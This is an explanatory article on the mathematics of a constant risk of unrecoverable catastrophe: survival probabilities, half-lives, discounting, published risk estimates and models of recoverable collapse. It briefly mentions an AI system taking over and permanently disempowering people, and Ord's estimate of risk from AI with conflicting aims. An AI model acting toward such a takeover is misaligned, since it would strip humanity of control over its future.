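# Constant risk of unrecoverable catastrophe: how it lowers expected utility, and how much improvement offsets it

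## Expected utility and catastrophes that cannot be undone

A constant risk of unrecoverable catastrophe is a chance, the same in every period, of an event after which things never get better. This risk lowers the expected utility of every future period, and lowers it more for later periods. Suppose life is worth 100 units of utility per period, each period carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that ends life for good, and a period counts only if its inhabitants survive it. The expected utility is then 90 for the first period, 81 for the second and 72.9 for the third.

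| Period | Chance of surviving to its end | Utility if survived | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 81% | 100 | 81 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 100 | 72.9 |

In the example, someone who survives to the third period still finds life worth 100 and faces the same 10% risk as at the start. The third period's expected utility, calculated when that period begins, is therefore 90 again. It is lower only when calculated from today, because people must avoid the catastrophe three times to get the third period's utility and only once to get the first's.

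### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, or how strongly someone prefers it to the alternatives. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

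Expected utility depends on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are, as well as on their order. If the walker's utilities are instead 8 for staying dry without an umbrella, 4 for carrying one and 2 for getting wet, the order of preference is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4.

Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing pays 10,000 on average, and in his view a rich man could sensibly buy it for 9,000 but a poor man could not. For the same reason, doubling a society's income does not necessarily double its utility.

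The utility of a surviving period, u, can belong to one person, a family or everybody. In writing on humanity's future, u is usually the total value of the lives people live in a century. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, splits u into the number of beings alive and the average value of their lives, so u rises if either does. Adding up lives this way assumes that different people's utilities can be compared, which a measure of preference alone does not establish.

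The expected utility of a period is the chance of surviving to the end of it multiplied by u. Total expected utility is the sum over all periods from now on. In the example, the first three periods contribute 90, 81 and 72.9, for a total of 243.9, compared with 300 if there were no risk. Each period adds less than the one before, but the total keeps rising. A decision-maker who follows expected utility theory compares totals, but the effect of the risk is easier to see in single periods, where the risk lowers expected utility and any improvement in life raises it.

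### What a constant, independent risk assumes

The risk per period, r, is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a period, given that it has not happened before. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. In the example, r is 10% in every period, but the chance as of today that the catastrophe will happen in the third period is 8.1%, because there is only an 81% chance that the first two periods pass safely, and 10% of 81% is 8.1%. Cumulative risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in a given stretch of time. Over the three periods it is 10% + 9% + 8.1% = 27.1%, a little less than the 30% found by adding 10% three times.

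A value of r is only meaningful if the length of the period is given. A risk of ten per cent per century is grave, but at ten per cent per year, the chance of surviving a century would be only about one in 38,000. Sittler suggests using a period, such as a century, that is long enough that the risk is not too small to think about intuitively.

"Constant" means that r is the same in every period. "Independent" means that getting through one period gives no information about the risk in the next. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A test pilot who flies a familiar aircraft this year and a more dangerous one next year faces risks that are independent but not constant. The reverse is true of a bridge with a suspected flaw. Its chance of collapse is unknown but the same each time a lorry crosses, and each safe crossing is evidence against the flaw, so an observer should lower their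 estimate of that chance.

Whether humanity's position resembles the bridge depends on the source of the danger. If most of the risk comes from a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, then surviving a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had dealt with them, and Sittler concludes that only a falling r is plausible. He finds a constant risk easier to believe under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's analogy, in which inventing is like drawing balls from an urn and some of the balls may be fatal. If the urn is bottomless, the next draw still carries some independent risk after a long run of harmless ones.

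### A state that is entered once and never left

A catastrophe is unrecoverable if the world can never leave the state that follows it, which probability theorists call an absorbing state. In each period, a world that is still intact falls into this state with probability r and stays intact with probability 1 − r.

Compare a farm that loses its whole crop in one year out of ten and sows again the next spring. In a bad year the loss is total, yet if a full crop counts as 100, the expected crop is 90 in the first year, 90 in the third and 90 in the hundredth. Take away the chance to sow again and the figures become 90, 81 and 72.9. The yearly risk and the size of the first loss are the same in both cases, and the whole of the decline comes from the missing recovery. (Many real disasters lie somewhere between, with a recovery that is slow or incomplete.)

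For humanity as a whole, the main candidate for an unrecoverable catastrophe is what Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe, which he defines as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Sittler points out how broad this definition is. Besides extinction, it covers a stable, repressive world regime under which lives go badly, and a civilisation that survives but never spreads into space. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, add the case of an AI system that takes over and permanently disempowers people without killing them. Extinction is clearly unrecoverable, but the other outcomes count only if they are permanent, which is harder to be sure of.

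A ten per cent risk is plausible if the period is a century. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) collects several estimates for the time up to 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six. Participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees gives 50% for a collapse of civilisation, but people might rebuild after a collapse, so his figure is not an estimate of r as used here. These are all judgements about one period, and they do not by themselves support the assumption that the same risk recurs in every later century.

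### Why the catastrophe counts as zero

Analysts usually give every period after the catastrophe a utility of zero. In the case of extinction, this is because nobody is left whose life could go well or badly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic model of the gains and losses from pausing science, makes the same assumption about an event that destroys civilisation. The zero point of a utility scale is also a choice, so analysts could assign zero to these periods even if the catastrophe left people alive.

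The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to show that the zero and unit of a utility scale can be chosen freely. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales describe the same preferences. Multiplying all the utilities by any positive number and adding any constant doesn't change which options have the highest expected utility.

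Percentages do change with the scale. Bangkok's utility is 75% of Cardiff's on the first scale and 80% on the second, and neither figure is more correct. For the same reason, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A claim that utility grows by 2% a year has no definite meaning unless it specifies which state has utility zero.

Setting the utility of the state after the catastrophe to zero makes percentages of utility meaningful. Only the unit is then left to choose, and changing it doesn't affect percentages, just as with lengths in inches or centimetres. The percentages can also be understood in terms of risk. On the first holiday scale, Amsterdam has utility zero and Bangkok has 75% of Cardiff's utility, so Bangkok is exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. The same reasoning applies to a single period, considered by itself, with the catastrophe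 as the worst outcome. Raising utility from 100 to 125 means improving life so much that an 80% chance of the better life and a 20% chance of the catastrophe is exactly as good as the old life for certain.

The convention requires the state after the catastrophe to have one fixed level of utility, the same whenever the catastrophe strikes and forever afterwards. That level also affects the percentage gain from an improvement. Suppose the catastrophe is a lasting tyranny worth −50, on a scale where non-existence is 0 and ordinary life is 100. Ordinary life is then worth 150 more than the tyranny, so an improvement of 15 units is a gain of 10%. If the catastrophe were extinction, the same improvement would be a gain of 15%. The worse the aftermath, the smaller the percentage gain from a given improvement, because people have more to lose from the catastrophe.

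Finally, u must be positive, meaning that surviving must be better than the catastrophe. Future-pessimism is Sittler's name for the view that most of the future would be bad. On that view, if the alternative is extinction, a longer future would generally do more harm than good, and the decline in the table would be welcome.

### Where the calculation comes from

The arithmetic was used in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, before it was applied to humanity's future. Economists adopted it to study people who do not know how long they will live. Growiec and Prettner trace the idea to Irving Fisher, who in 1930 treated uncertain survival as a reason to prefer consumption now to consumption later. They build on Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model of "perpetual youth", in which the risk of death is the same at every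 age.

Their own model adds a constant risk of human extinction to the individual's constant risk of death. For a purely selfish person the two work in the same way. If the risk of dying is 1% a year and the risk of extinction 0.1%, such a person simply faces r = 1.099% a year. A family is in a different position, because births can make up for deaths. When its numbers hold steady, only the 0.1% still counts against its future. One person's death is unrecoverable for that person and recoverable for the family, whereas extinction is unrecoverable for both. (Growiec and Prettner count a period's utility even if death or extinction comes during it. On their timing the opening example would read 100, 90, 81, with the same proportional fall from each period to the next.)

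Economists began studying larger catastrophes through work on the environment. Martin and Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes*, name a 1976 paper by Maureen Cropper as one of the earliest treatments. The approach that dominates the debate about existential risk came later, from philosophy. In unpublished notes titled *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) used a simple model to estimate the value of making an existential catastrophe less likely, and found it large but not overwhelming. Sittler extended Ord's notes to include population and quality of life. Some bibliographies list his paper as Adamczewski (2017), which is why some writers refer to an Ord–Adamczewski model.

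The best-known statement of that model is now the Simple Model in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023). It assumes that each century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so no value follows it. This is the opening example with centuries as the periods and no final period.

Ord, Sittler and Thorstad all use the calculation to work out the value of reducing the risk. Two simpler questions come first: how fast a constant risk lowers expected utility, and how much better life must become for survivors to offset this loss.

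## How a constant risk wears expected utility down

An intact world gets through the next period with probability 1 − r. To reach the end of the second period it must get through both, and because the risks are independent, the chance of that is (1 − r) × (1 − r). Every further period multiplies the chance by 1 − r again. After t periods the survival probability is therefore

(1 − r)^t.

Sittler writes the general case, in which the risk can differ between periods, as the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₜ). If the risk is a constant r, all the factors are equal and the product simplifies to (1 − r)ᵗ.

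When u is also the same in every period, the expected utility of period t is u(1 − r)^t. Expected utility falls by the same proportion, r, each period, so the absolute drops get smaller and it never reaches zero. In the opening example, with u at 100 and a 10% risk, it falls by 9 units between the first and second periods but by only about 1.2 between the 20th and the 21st.

To find the total over an endless future, call it S and write it out:

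S = u(1 − r) + u(1 − r)² + u(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from S leaves rS = u(1 − r), so

S = u(1 − r)/r.

In the example, the total is 100 × 0.9/0.1 = 900, whereas without the risk it would be infinite. An endless future with a 10% risk in each period is worth as much as nine safe periods followed by nothing.

If u is 1, the same formula gives the expected number of further periods that humanity completes, (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 50% per century, this is one century.

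The first t periods contribute a fraction 1 − (1 − r)^t of the total expected utility, which is also the probability of a catastrophe within those periods. In the example, the first three periods contribute 243.9 of the 900 units, or 27.1%, and the chance of a catastrophe during them is also 27.1%. A higher risk places a larger share of the expected utility in the near future.

### Half-life and expected duration

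The half-life of a world under constant risk is the time after which its survival probability has fallen to one half. Solving (1 − r)^t = 1/2 for t gives

t = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small risks this is close to 0.69/r. The expected utility of a period halves over the same time if u is constant.

| Risk per century | Half-life (centuries) | Expected further centuries | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
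|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 3.8 | 5 | 16% | 1 in 83 million |
| 1% | 69 | 99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 999 | 99% | 90% |

The expected duration is longer than the half-life because a minority of very long futures raises the average. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity is more likely than not to be gone before the 70th century ends, but on average it survives 99 full centuries.

Half of that average comes from the first 69 centuries. Sittler attributes this half to futures that last 69 centuries or less, but his sum also includes the first 69 centuries of longer futures. The shorter futures alone account for less than a sixth of the expected duration.

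So far the catastrophe has had one chance to strike in each period, but it could also strike at any moment. If a century is divided into n equal parts, each with a risk of r/n, the chance of surviving the century is (1 − r/n)^n, which approaches e^(−r) as n grows (e is about 2.718). Over t centuries, the survival probability is e^(−rt).

In this continuous form r is a rate, and the chance of catastrophe within one century is 1 − e^(−r), slightly less than r. A rate of 1/6 per century gives a chance of 15.4%, compared with 16.7% in the period-by-period version. At rates of 1% or below, the difference hardly matters. The formulas are also simpler in the continuous form, where the half-life is ln 2/r and total expected utility is u/r.

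A survivorship curve plots the probability of survival over time. Sandberg (2017) drew such curves for humanity in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. The half-life is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the expected duration is the area under the curve. On a logarithmic probability scale, a constant risk gives a straight downward line, which is steeper when the risk is higher. If the risk changes, the line bends. A one-off danger, such as a single hazardous experiment, shifts the rest of the line down without changing its slope.

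In Sandberg's simplest model, disasters of varying size strike at random, and humanity recovers fully from each one that leaves survivors. Suppose a disaster strikes once in a thousand years on average, and one in a hundred kills everybody. The risk of extinction is then 1 in 100,000 a year. The sizes of the other disasters don't affect the curve.

There is some evidence that species face a roughly constant risk of extinction. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that the extinction rate within a family of species stays about the same regardless of the species' age. Sandberg cites a later study of foraminifera, a group of single-celled sea creatures, in which the risk rose from 8% per million years for species one million years old to 17% for those 40 million years old. Because the risk only about doubled over that time, he concludes that natural survival is roughly exponential, though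 this evidence comes from species that could not build weapons.

### Converting between years and centuries

A century is survived only if all hundred of its years are, so

1 − r(century) = (1 − r(year))^100.

At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so the risk per century is 9.5%. A risk of 1/6 per century corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.18%, because the chance of surviving the century is 5/6, and the hundredth root of 5/6 is 0.99818.

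Confusing a risk per century with a risk per year changes the half-life by a factor of about a hundred. A risk of 0.1% has a half-life of 693 centuries if it applies per century, but 693 years if it applies per year. At the yearly rate, a world that began at the time of the Black Death would have had about an even chance of surviving until today.

### Common misreadings

When the risk is constant, a long run of safe periods leaves the chance of catastrophe in the next period unchanged. The chance of surviving t more periods after surviving s is (1 − r)^(s+t) divided by (1 − r)^s, which is (1 − r)^t, the same as at the start. At 1% per century, a civilisation that has lasted 500 centuries can still expect 99 more. Human lives are a misleading comparison because, unlike the risk in this model, a person's risk of death rises steeply with age, so a healthy 95-year-old can expect less time than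 a healthy child.

Adding up the yearly risks overstates the chance of catastrophe over a century. Adding 0.1% a hundred times gives 10%, close to the correct 9.5%, but adding 1% a hundred times gives 100% when the correct figure is 63%, and adding 1.5% gives an impossible 150%. The sum is too high because it counts the full risk of the 60th year even in cases where the world ended in the 20th. It equals the expected number of catastrophes if the world were restored after each one, not the chance of at least one. The two are nearly equal only when the sum is small.

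Even a small risk per period makes catastrophe likely over enough periods, because the chance of survival depends on the risk multiplied by the number of periods. Sittler considers a risk of one in a million per century over a billion years. That is ten million centuries, so the product is 10 and the survival probability is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. A risk of 0.1% a year over 10,000 years has the same product, so survival is about as unlikely. The same reasoning applies to a series of risky events. In another of Sittler's examples, humanity must develop 500 technologies, each with an independent 1% risk of ending it, and its chance of surviving all of them is below 1%.

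Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if the sum of the hazard rate over all future time is finite. Any constant rate above zero, however small, adds up to an infinite total, so the probability of survival approaches zero over time.

### The risks that analysts assume

Nobody can measure the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, so published figures come from personal judgement, humanity's record of survival, or asking which rates have believable consequences.

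In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. This is a personal judgement, and it covers every existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He attributes most of the risk to artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with people's, which he puts at one in ten. He estimates about one in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

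Ord warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The total risk could then be as low as 1 in 18, with a half-life of about twelve centuries, or as high as 1 in 2, with a half-life of one century. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA doubts that this range is wide enough and thinks that some figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

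Ord's estimate of one in six also assumes that people make a serious effort to reduce the danger. If they carried on as usual, he would put the risk at about one in three. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. The estimate is a weak basis for a constant r because it depends on this century's policies and changes within a few years.

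Extinction risk from natural dangers can be estimated more firmly, using how long humans have already survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies the constant-risk formula to find which yearly risks would make such long survival improbable. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, which all but rules out a risk that high. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, and applying the same one-in-ten standard to that period gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. These are upper bounds, so the true risk may be much lower.

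A long survival record might reflect luck, since only a species that survived could examine its own fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which early humans must develop science before they can examine the record. If science arrives through a single chance event, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would see a short record. The bias is severe only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time of close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

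The bounds cover only dangers that earlier humans also faced. Ord's one in six, converted to a yearly risk, is about 1,600 times the limit of 1 in 870,000, but the two are consistent because nearly all of his figure comes from technologies with no long record.

A third figure comes from climate economics. The *Stern Review*, led by Nicholas Stern and published by the British government in 2006, held that the only sound ethical reason to discount the utility of future generations was the chance that they would never exist. To choose a discount rate, the review compared the extinction risks that several rates implied. A rate of 1.5% a year implied a 78% chance of extinction within a century, which the review called implausibly high. It settled on 0.1%, the lowest rate in its table, and conceded that even this seemed high.

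An annual risk of 0.1% is high given how long humanity has survived. At that rate, the chance of surviving the past 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 10^87. The rate can be realistic only if most of the danger is new, but the *Stern Review* illustrates the event with a meteorite, which is an old danger.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate should be at least ten times lower. He puts it below 0.01% a year, or 1% a century, in both *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) and *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018). He points out that even asteroid strikes that do worldwide damage without threatening human survival happen only about once every 120,000 years.

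Ng also attributes the absence of visitors from other planets mostly to the distances between stars. Some writers instead take it as a sign that civilisations soon destroy themselves, which would imply a much higher rate. His own low rate is conditional, since he thinks the risk can stay small if people act responsibly over the next century or two. Ng and Ord could therefore both be right, if the risk is high now and much lower later.

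| Source | Risk per year | Risk per century | Half-life if the risk stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all existential catastrophes | 0.18% | 1/6 | 380 years |
| *Stern Review*, extinction | 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 years |
| Ng, extinction | below 0.01% | below 1% | over 6,900 years |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, natural extinction | below 1 in 870,000 | below 0.012% | over 600,000 years |

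The half-lives come from the formula, and none of these writers offers them as forecasts. Someone can accept an estimate of the current annual risk and still reject the assumption that it will stay the same indefinitely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay criticising Thorstad's use of such calculations, calls a 90% chance of surviving the next century believable, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.1% a year. But it calls the 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years implied by the same annual risk much too pessimistic.

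### Risk as a discount rate

Economists discount the future by multiplying later benefits by a weight that shrinks with time. Under a constant discount rate, the weight shrinks by the same proportion every period, and a constant risk has the same effect on expected utility. Suppose one planner faces a risk of 0.1% a year and cares equally about all generations, while another is sure that humanity will last forever but gives each year's utility 0.1% less weight than the year before. As long as nothing they do affects the risk, both will rank all plans in the same order.

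Their reasons are quite different. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey objected to the second planner's attitude in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Piacquadio (2017), in *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk*, compares this objection with the later view of Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, who thought it reasonable to discount future utility because future generations may not exist. The two views are compatible, because Ramsey's model assumed a community that goes on for ever and so included no risk of extinction.

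Discounting for risk and pure discounting give different weights to future suffering when survival is certain. Suppose buried waste will leak in 500 years, and engineers know that people will be living above it. A planner who discounts only for risk gives those people's suffering full weight. Ramsey illustrated pure discounting with a rate that halves the weight of utility every hundred years. At that rate, a planner would give the same suffering 1/32 of the weight of suffering today. A discount for risk should also change when people learn more about the danger or reduce it, while a preference for the present doesn't depend on those facts.

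If people in the future are richer, an extra unit of consumption will add less to their utility, which is a separate reason to discount consumption, even if extinction is impossible. In an example from the *Stern Review*, consumption grows by 2.5% a year and the value of an extra unit falls by 1.5% for each 1% of growth. The discount rate for consumption is then 3.75% a year with no extinction risk.

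The discount rate has an enormous effect over long periods. Ng calculates that $10,000 a year, starting 200 years from now and continuing forever, is worth $11.56 today at a discount rate of 5%. A stream of 10,000 units of utility a year over the same period, discounted only for an extinction risk of 0.01% a year, would be worth about 98 million units.

Extinction risk cannot explain the discount rates people show. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by 33% a year on average, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Even a 5% annual extinction risk would leave humanity a 0.6% chance of surviving a century.

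### Death, births and extinction

In Growiec and Prettner's model, births can make up for deaths within a family but not for extinction, so the two risks affect the discount rate differently. If M is the yearly risk of extinction and m is each person's yearly risk of death if humanity survives, someone who cares only about their own life gives each year's utility (1 − M)(1 − m) times the weight of the year before. With a 1% yearly risk of death and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, they give utility a hundred years ahead 33% of the weight of utility today.

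If births add a proportion b to a family's numbers each year, its size changes by a factor of (1 − m)(1 + b), and someone who adds up the utility of all its members weights each year by

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b).

When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, leaving only 1 − M. Utility delayed by the same hundred years then keeps 90% of its weight. This assumes the family is large enough that a run of bad luck won't wipe it out.

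If births exceed deaths, the family's total utility grows with its numbers. Growth of 0.5% a year would outweigh a 0.1% extinction risk, and the expected total would be infinite. For someone who cares about the average utility of those alive rather than the total, the weight is 1 − M whatever the population growth.

Growiec and Prettner also take the standpoint of a gene, for which a birth doesn't fully replace a death because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Individual death then stays in the discount rate even when the population is stable, and so does all of M.

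Another case in the model shows that the discounting comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. If everyone knew the date, the years before it would not be discounted for extinction, and the years after it would have zero weight. A constant risk spreads the possible dates over the whole future, and averaging over them gives each year a weight that declines smoothly with time.

### Whether admitting the risk weakens the case for prevention

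Growiec and Prettner use this model to derive what they call the paradox of doom. When people come to believe that M is higher, they discount the future more, so investments whose benefits come later look less attractive. The two economists count investments in preventing extinction among these. On this view, an accurate warning could make people less willing to act on it. The economists allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk.

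That exception covers most prevention, because nobody has a reason to pay for a safety measure they expect to do nothing. The conclusion also can't hold at the starting point Growiec and Prettner describe, where governments behave as if M were about zero. People who see no risk have no incentive to reduce it, so acknowledging the danger can only give them more incentive at first.

Ng uses the example of a house threatened by bushfire to show what the paradox leaves out. The greater the threat, the less sense it makes to redecorate, since the owner may not enjoy the result for long. But a greater threat may strengthen the case for clearing the vegetation around the house, because there is more danger to remove. He adds that it can also weaken that case, since a house in greater danger is worth less to protect.

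Which effect is larger depends on how the measure works. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year for other reasons, and a measure would remove all of this year's extinction risk. If that risk is 0.1% in every year, the measure is worth about 9% of a year's utility. If the risk is 1% in every year, the measure is worth about 50%, over five times as much.

If the measure removes a fixed 0.05 percentage points of this year's risk, whatever the total, its value falls from about 4.5% of a year's utility to 2.5%, in line with the paradox. With no other discounting, removing a given share of one year's risk is worth the same at either level of risk.

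The timing of the risk also matters. A higher risk in later years makes the future less valuable, which weakens the reason to protect it now. Conversely, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the prospect of a more valuable future justifies more spending on safety today. A higher risk this year, with later risks unchanged, doesn't weaken the reason to protect the future, and it gives a safety measure more risk to remove.

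Climate models support the same conclusion as Ng's example. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean et al. compared policies that alter the chance of an early extinction, and found that the best policy depended more on this risk than on ordinary climate damage. Their model describes what a planner ought to choose, whereas Growiec and Prettner also want to explain why real societies spend so little on prevention. Growiec and Prettner's account could still be right about psychology if fear of extinction makes people live for the moment without asking what would help prevent it.

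The paradox is strongest for measures that take a long time to work. A treaty or research programme that reduces the danger only after 50 years is useless if the catastrophe comes first. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for those 50 years is 95% at a risk of 0.1% a year, but only 61% at 1% a year.

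## Catastrophes that can be recovered from, wholly or in part

Expected utility falls geometrically only because nobody can undo the catastrophe. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave the best-known argument for setting such catastrophes apart from all others. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

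Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Parfit expected utilitarians to agree because of the happiness that extinction would prevent. He expected people who care more about science, art and justice to agree too, since the highest achievements in all three probably lie ahead.

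The argument holds only if the surviving 1% would recover and humanity's expected future, not just its possible future, is long. If Ord's risk of one in six per century stayed constant, humanity could expect only five more full centuries, however long the Earth remained habitable.

### A world that collapses and recovers

Suppose that an intact world collapses with probability p per period, and a collapsed world recovers with probability q. An intact period is worth u and a collapsed one zero. If x is the chance that the world is intact now, the chance one period later is

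x(1 − p) + (1 − x)q.

The first term covers worlds that were intact and stayed so, and the second covers worlds that had collapsed and recovered. The chance stops changing when collapses and recoveries balance, so that xp = (1 − x)q. This happens at

x = q/(p + q).

With p at 1% and q at 2%, x settles at two thirds. Expected utility therefore falls from 100 towards 66.7 but no lower, even if collapses keep occurring. If life in a collapsed world were worth 30 instead of zero, expected utility would settle at 76.7.

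Now let one collapse in ten be permanent. An intact world then has a 0.1% chance per period of collapsing for good and a 0.9% chance of a collapse from which it can recover. If y is the chance of being in a recoverable collapse, the chances one period later are

0.99x + 0.02y for an intact world, and

0.009x + 0.98y for a recoverable collapse.

After a while both chances shrink by the same factor, k, each period. Substituting k into the two expressions gives (k − 0.99)(k − 0.98) = 0.00018, and the larger solution is k = 0.99932. The decline is again geometric, but at about 0.07% per period instead of 1%.

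| Periods from now | Expected utility, all collapses recoverable | One in ten permanent | All permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 66.7 | 34.1 | 0.004 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart for the first ten periods. Recoverable collapses lower the level of expected utility, but only permanent collapses keep it falling in the long run.

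Over an endless future, the expected number of further intact periods is 99 if every collapse is permanent and 999 if only one in ten is. The second figure is the same as if the recoverable collapses never happened, because a recoverable collapse only postpones the intact periods. That delay lowers expected utility only if people discount the future or have a deadline, such as the end of the Earth's habitability.

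The rate of decline is 0.07% rather than 0.1% because the model optimistically assumes that a collapsed world is safe from further harm. If the survivors of a collapse faced a 0.1% risk of extinction per period, the rate would be exactly 0.1%, and a higher risk would make the decline faster.

### Whether survivors would recover

The one-in-ten figure is only an example, and there is little evidence about the true value. Natural dangers would probably leave survivors enough time to rebuild. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for the risk of natural extinction. At that limit, people who needed 10,000 years to rebuild would have about a 99% chance of lasting that long.

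Survivors of a collapse might last and still not rebuild industrial civilisation. In an argument summarised in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, the philosopher Karim Jebari points out that agriculture arose independently in many societies, but industry in only one. China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients for industry but did not develop it. He expects agriculture to return after a collapse, but thinks industry may have been a "lucky shot". The forum essay *Irrecoverable collapse* adds that people have already burned the fossil fuels that were easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution could not follow the path of the first.

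Nor does population necessarily bounce back. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, compared three theories of how many children people have:

- In Thomas Malthus's theory, natural resources limit the population, so it grows back after any loss that leaves survivors.
- If families aim for the size that social norms favour, fewer parents have fewer children, and nothing restores the old total.
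- In the Barro–Becker model, a standard one in economics, the decision depends on wealth and wages. After a plague that spares buildings and machines, both rise. Children become easier to afford, but time spent raising them costs more in lost wages. With the values that Alexandrie and Eden chose, the permanent fall in population can be proportionally larger than the original loss.

A war might also destroy people and capital in equal proportion. Wages would then stay the same, and in the Barro–Becker model the population would be permanently smaller by that proportion.

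This would reverse Parfit's ranking. If a war that kills 99% of people also makes every later generation 99% smaller, and value depends on the number of lives, then the war destroys 99% of the future's value and killing the last survivors destroys only the remaining 1%. The reversal holds only if the same influences on family size persist for a very long time, and Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their estimates.

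A civilisation that recovers from one catastrophe may collapse again. The forum essay *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats civilisation as moving between stages, from bare survival through farming and industry to settlements around other stars, where its author considers it safe. It may collapse several times on the way. In the simplest version of the model, the chances are the same after every collapse, as with p and q above. In another, they get worse because each civilisation uses up the most accessible coal, phosphorus and other resources.

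The expected number of intact periods falls sharply if each collapse is more likely to be permanent than the last. Suppose the first collapse has a 10% chance of being permanent, the second 20%, and so on until the tenth is certain to be. It then takes 3.7 collapses on average to reach a permanent one, instead of the ten it would take if the chance stayed at 10%, and the expected number of intact periods drops from 999 to about 365.

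### Losses that growth can make good

Some catastrophes do lasting damage without stopping progress. In Martin and Pindyck's model, each catastrophe permanently removes a random proportion of consumption, after which growth resumes at its old rate. If consumption grows by 2% a year, a society that loses 20% needs about 11 years to regain its former level. But its consumption stays 20% below the path it would otherwise have followed, and another catastrophe can occur at any time.

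Whether growth keeps up is easiest to work out for logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Let h be the growth rate of consumption, λ the average number of catastrophes per year, and φ the average amount by which each lowers the logarithm of consumption. (For small losses, φ is close to the proportion lost.) If consumption starts at C₀, the expected logarithm after t years is

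ln C₀ + (h − λφ)t.

Expected utility rises if h is greater than λφ. Martin and Pindyck offer rough figures for seven kinds of catastrophe, counting deaths as equivalent losses of consumption. The last column below gives λφ for each.

| Catastrophe | Expected number per century | Average loss of consumption | Reduction in yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 16.7% | 0.40 |
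| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.6% | 0.24 |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3.0% | 0.12 |
| Floods | 17 | 1.0% | 0.17 |
| Storms | 14 | 1.0% | 0.14 |
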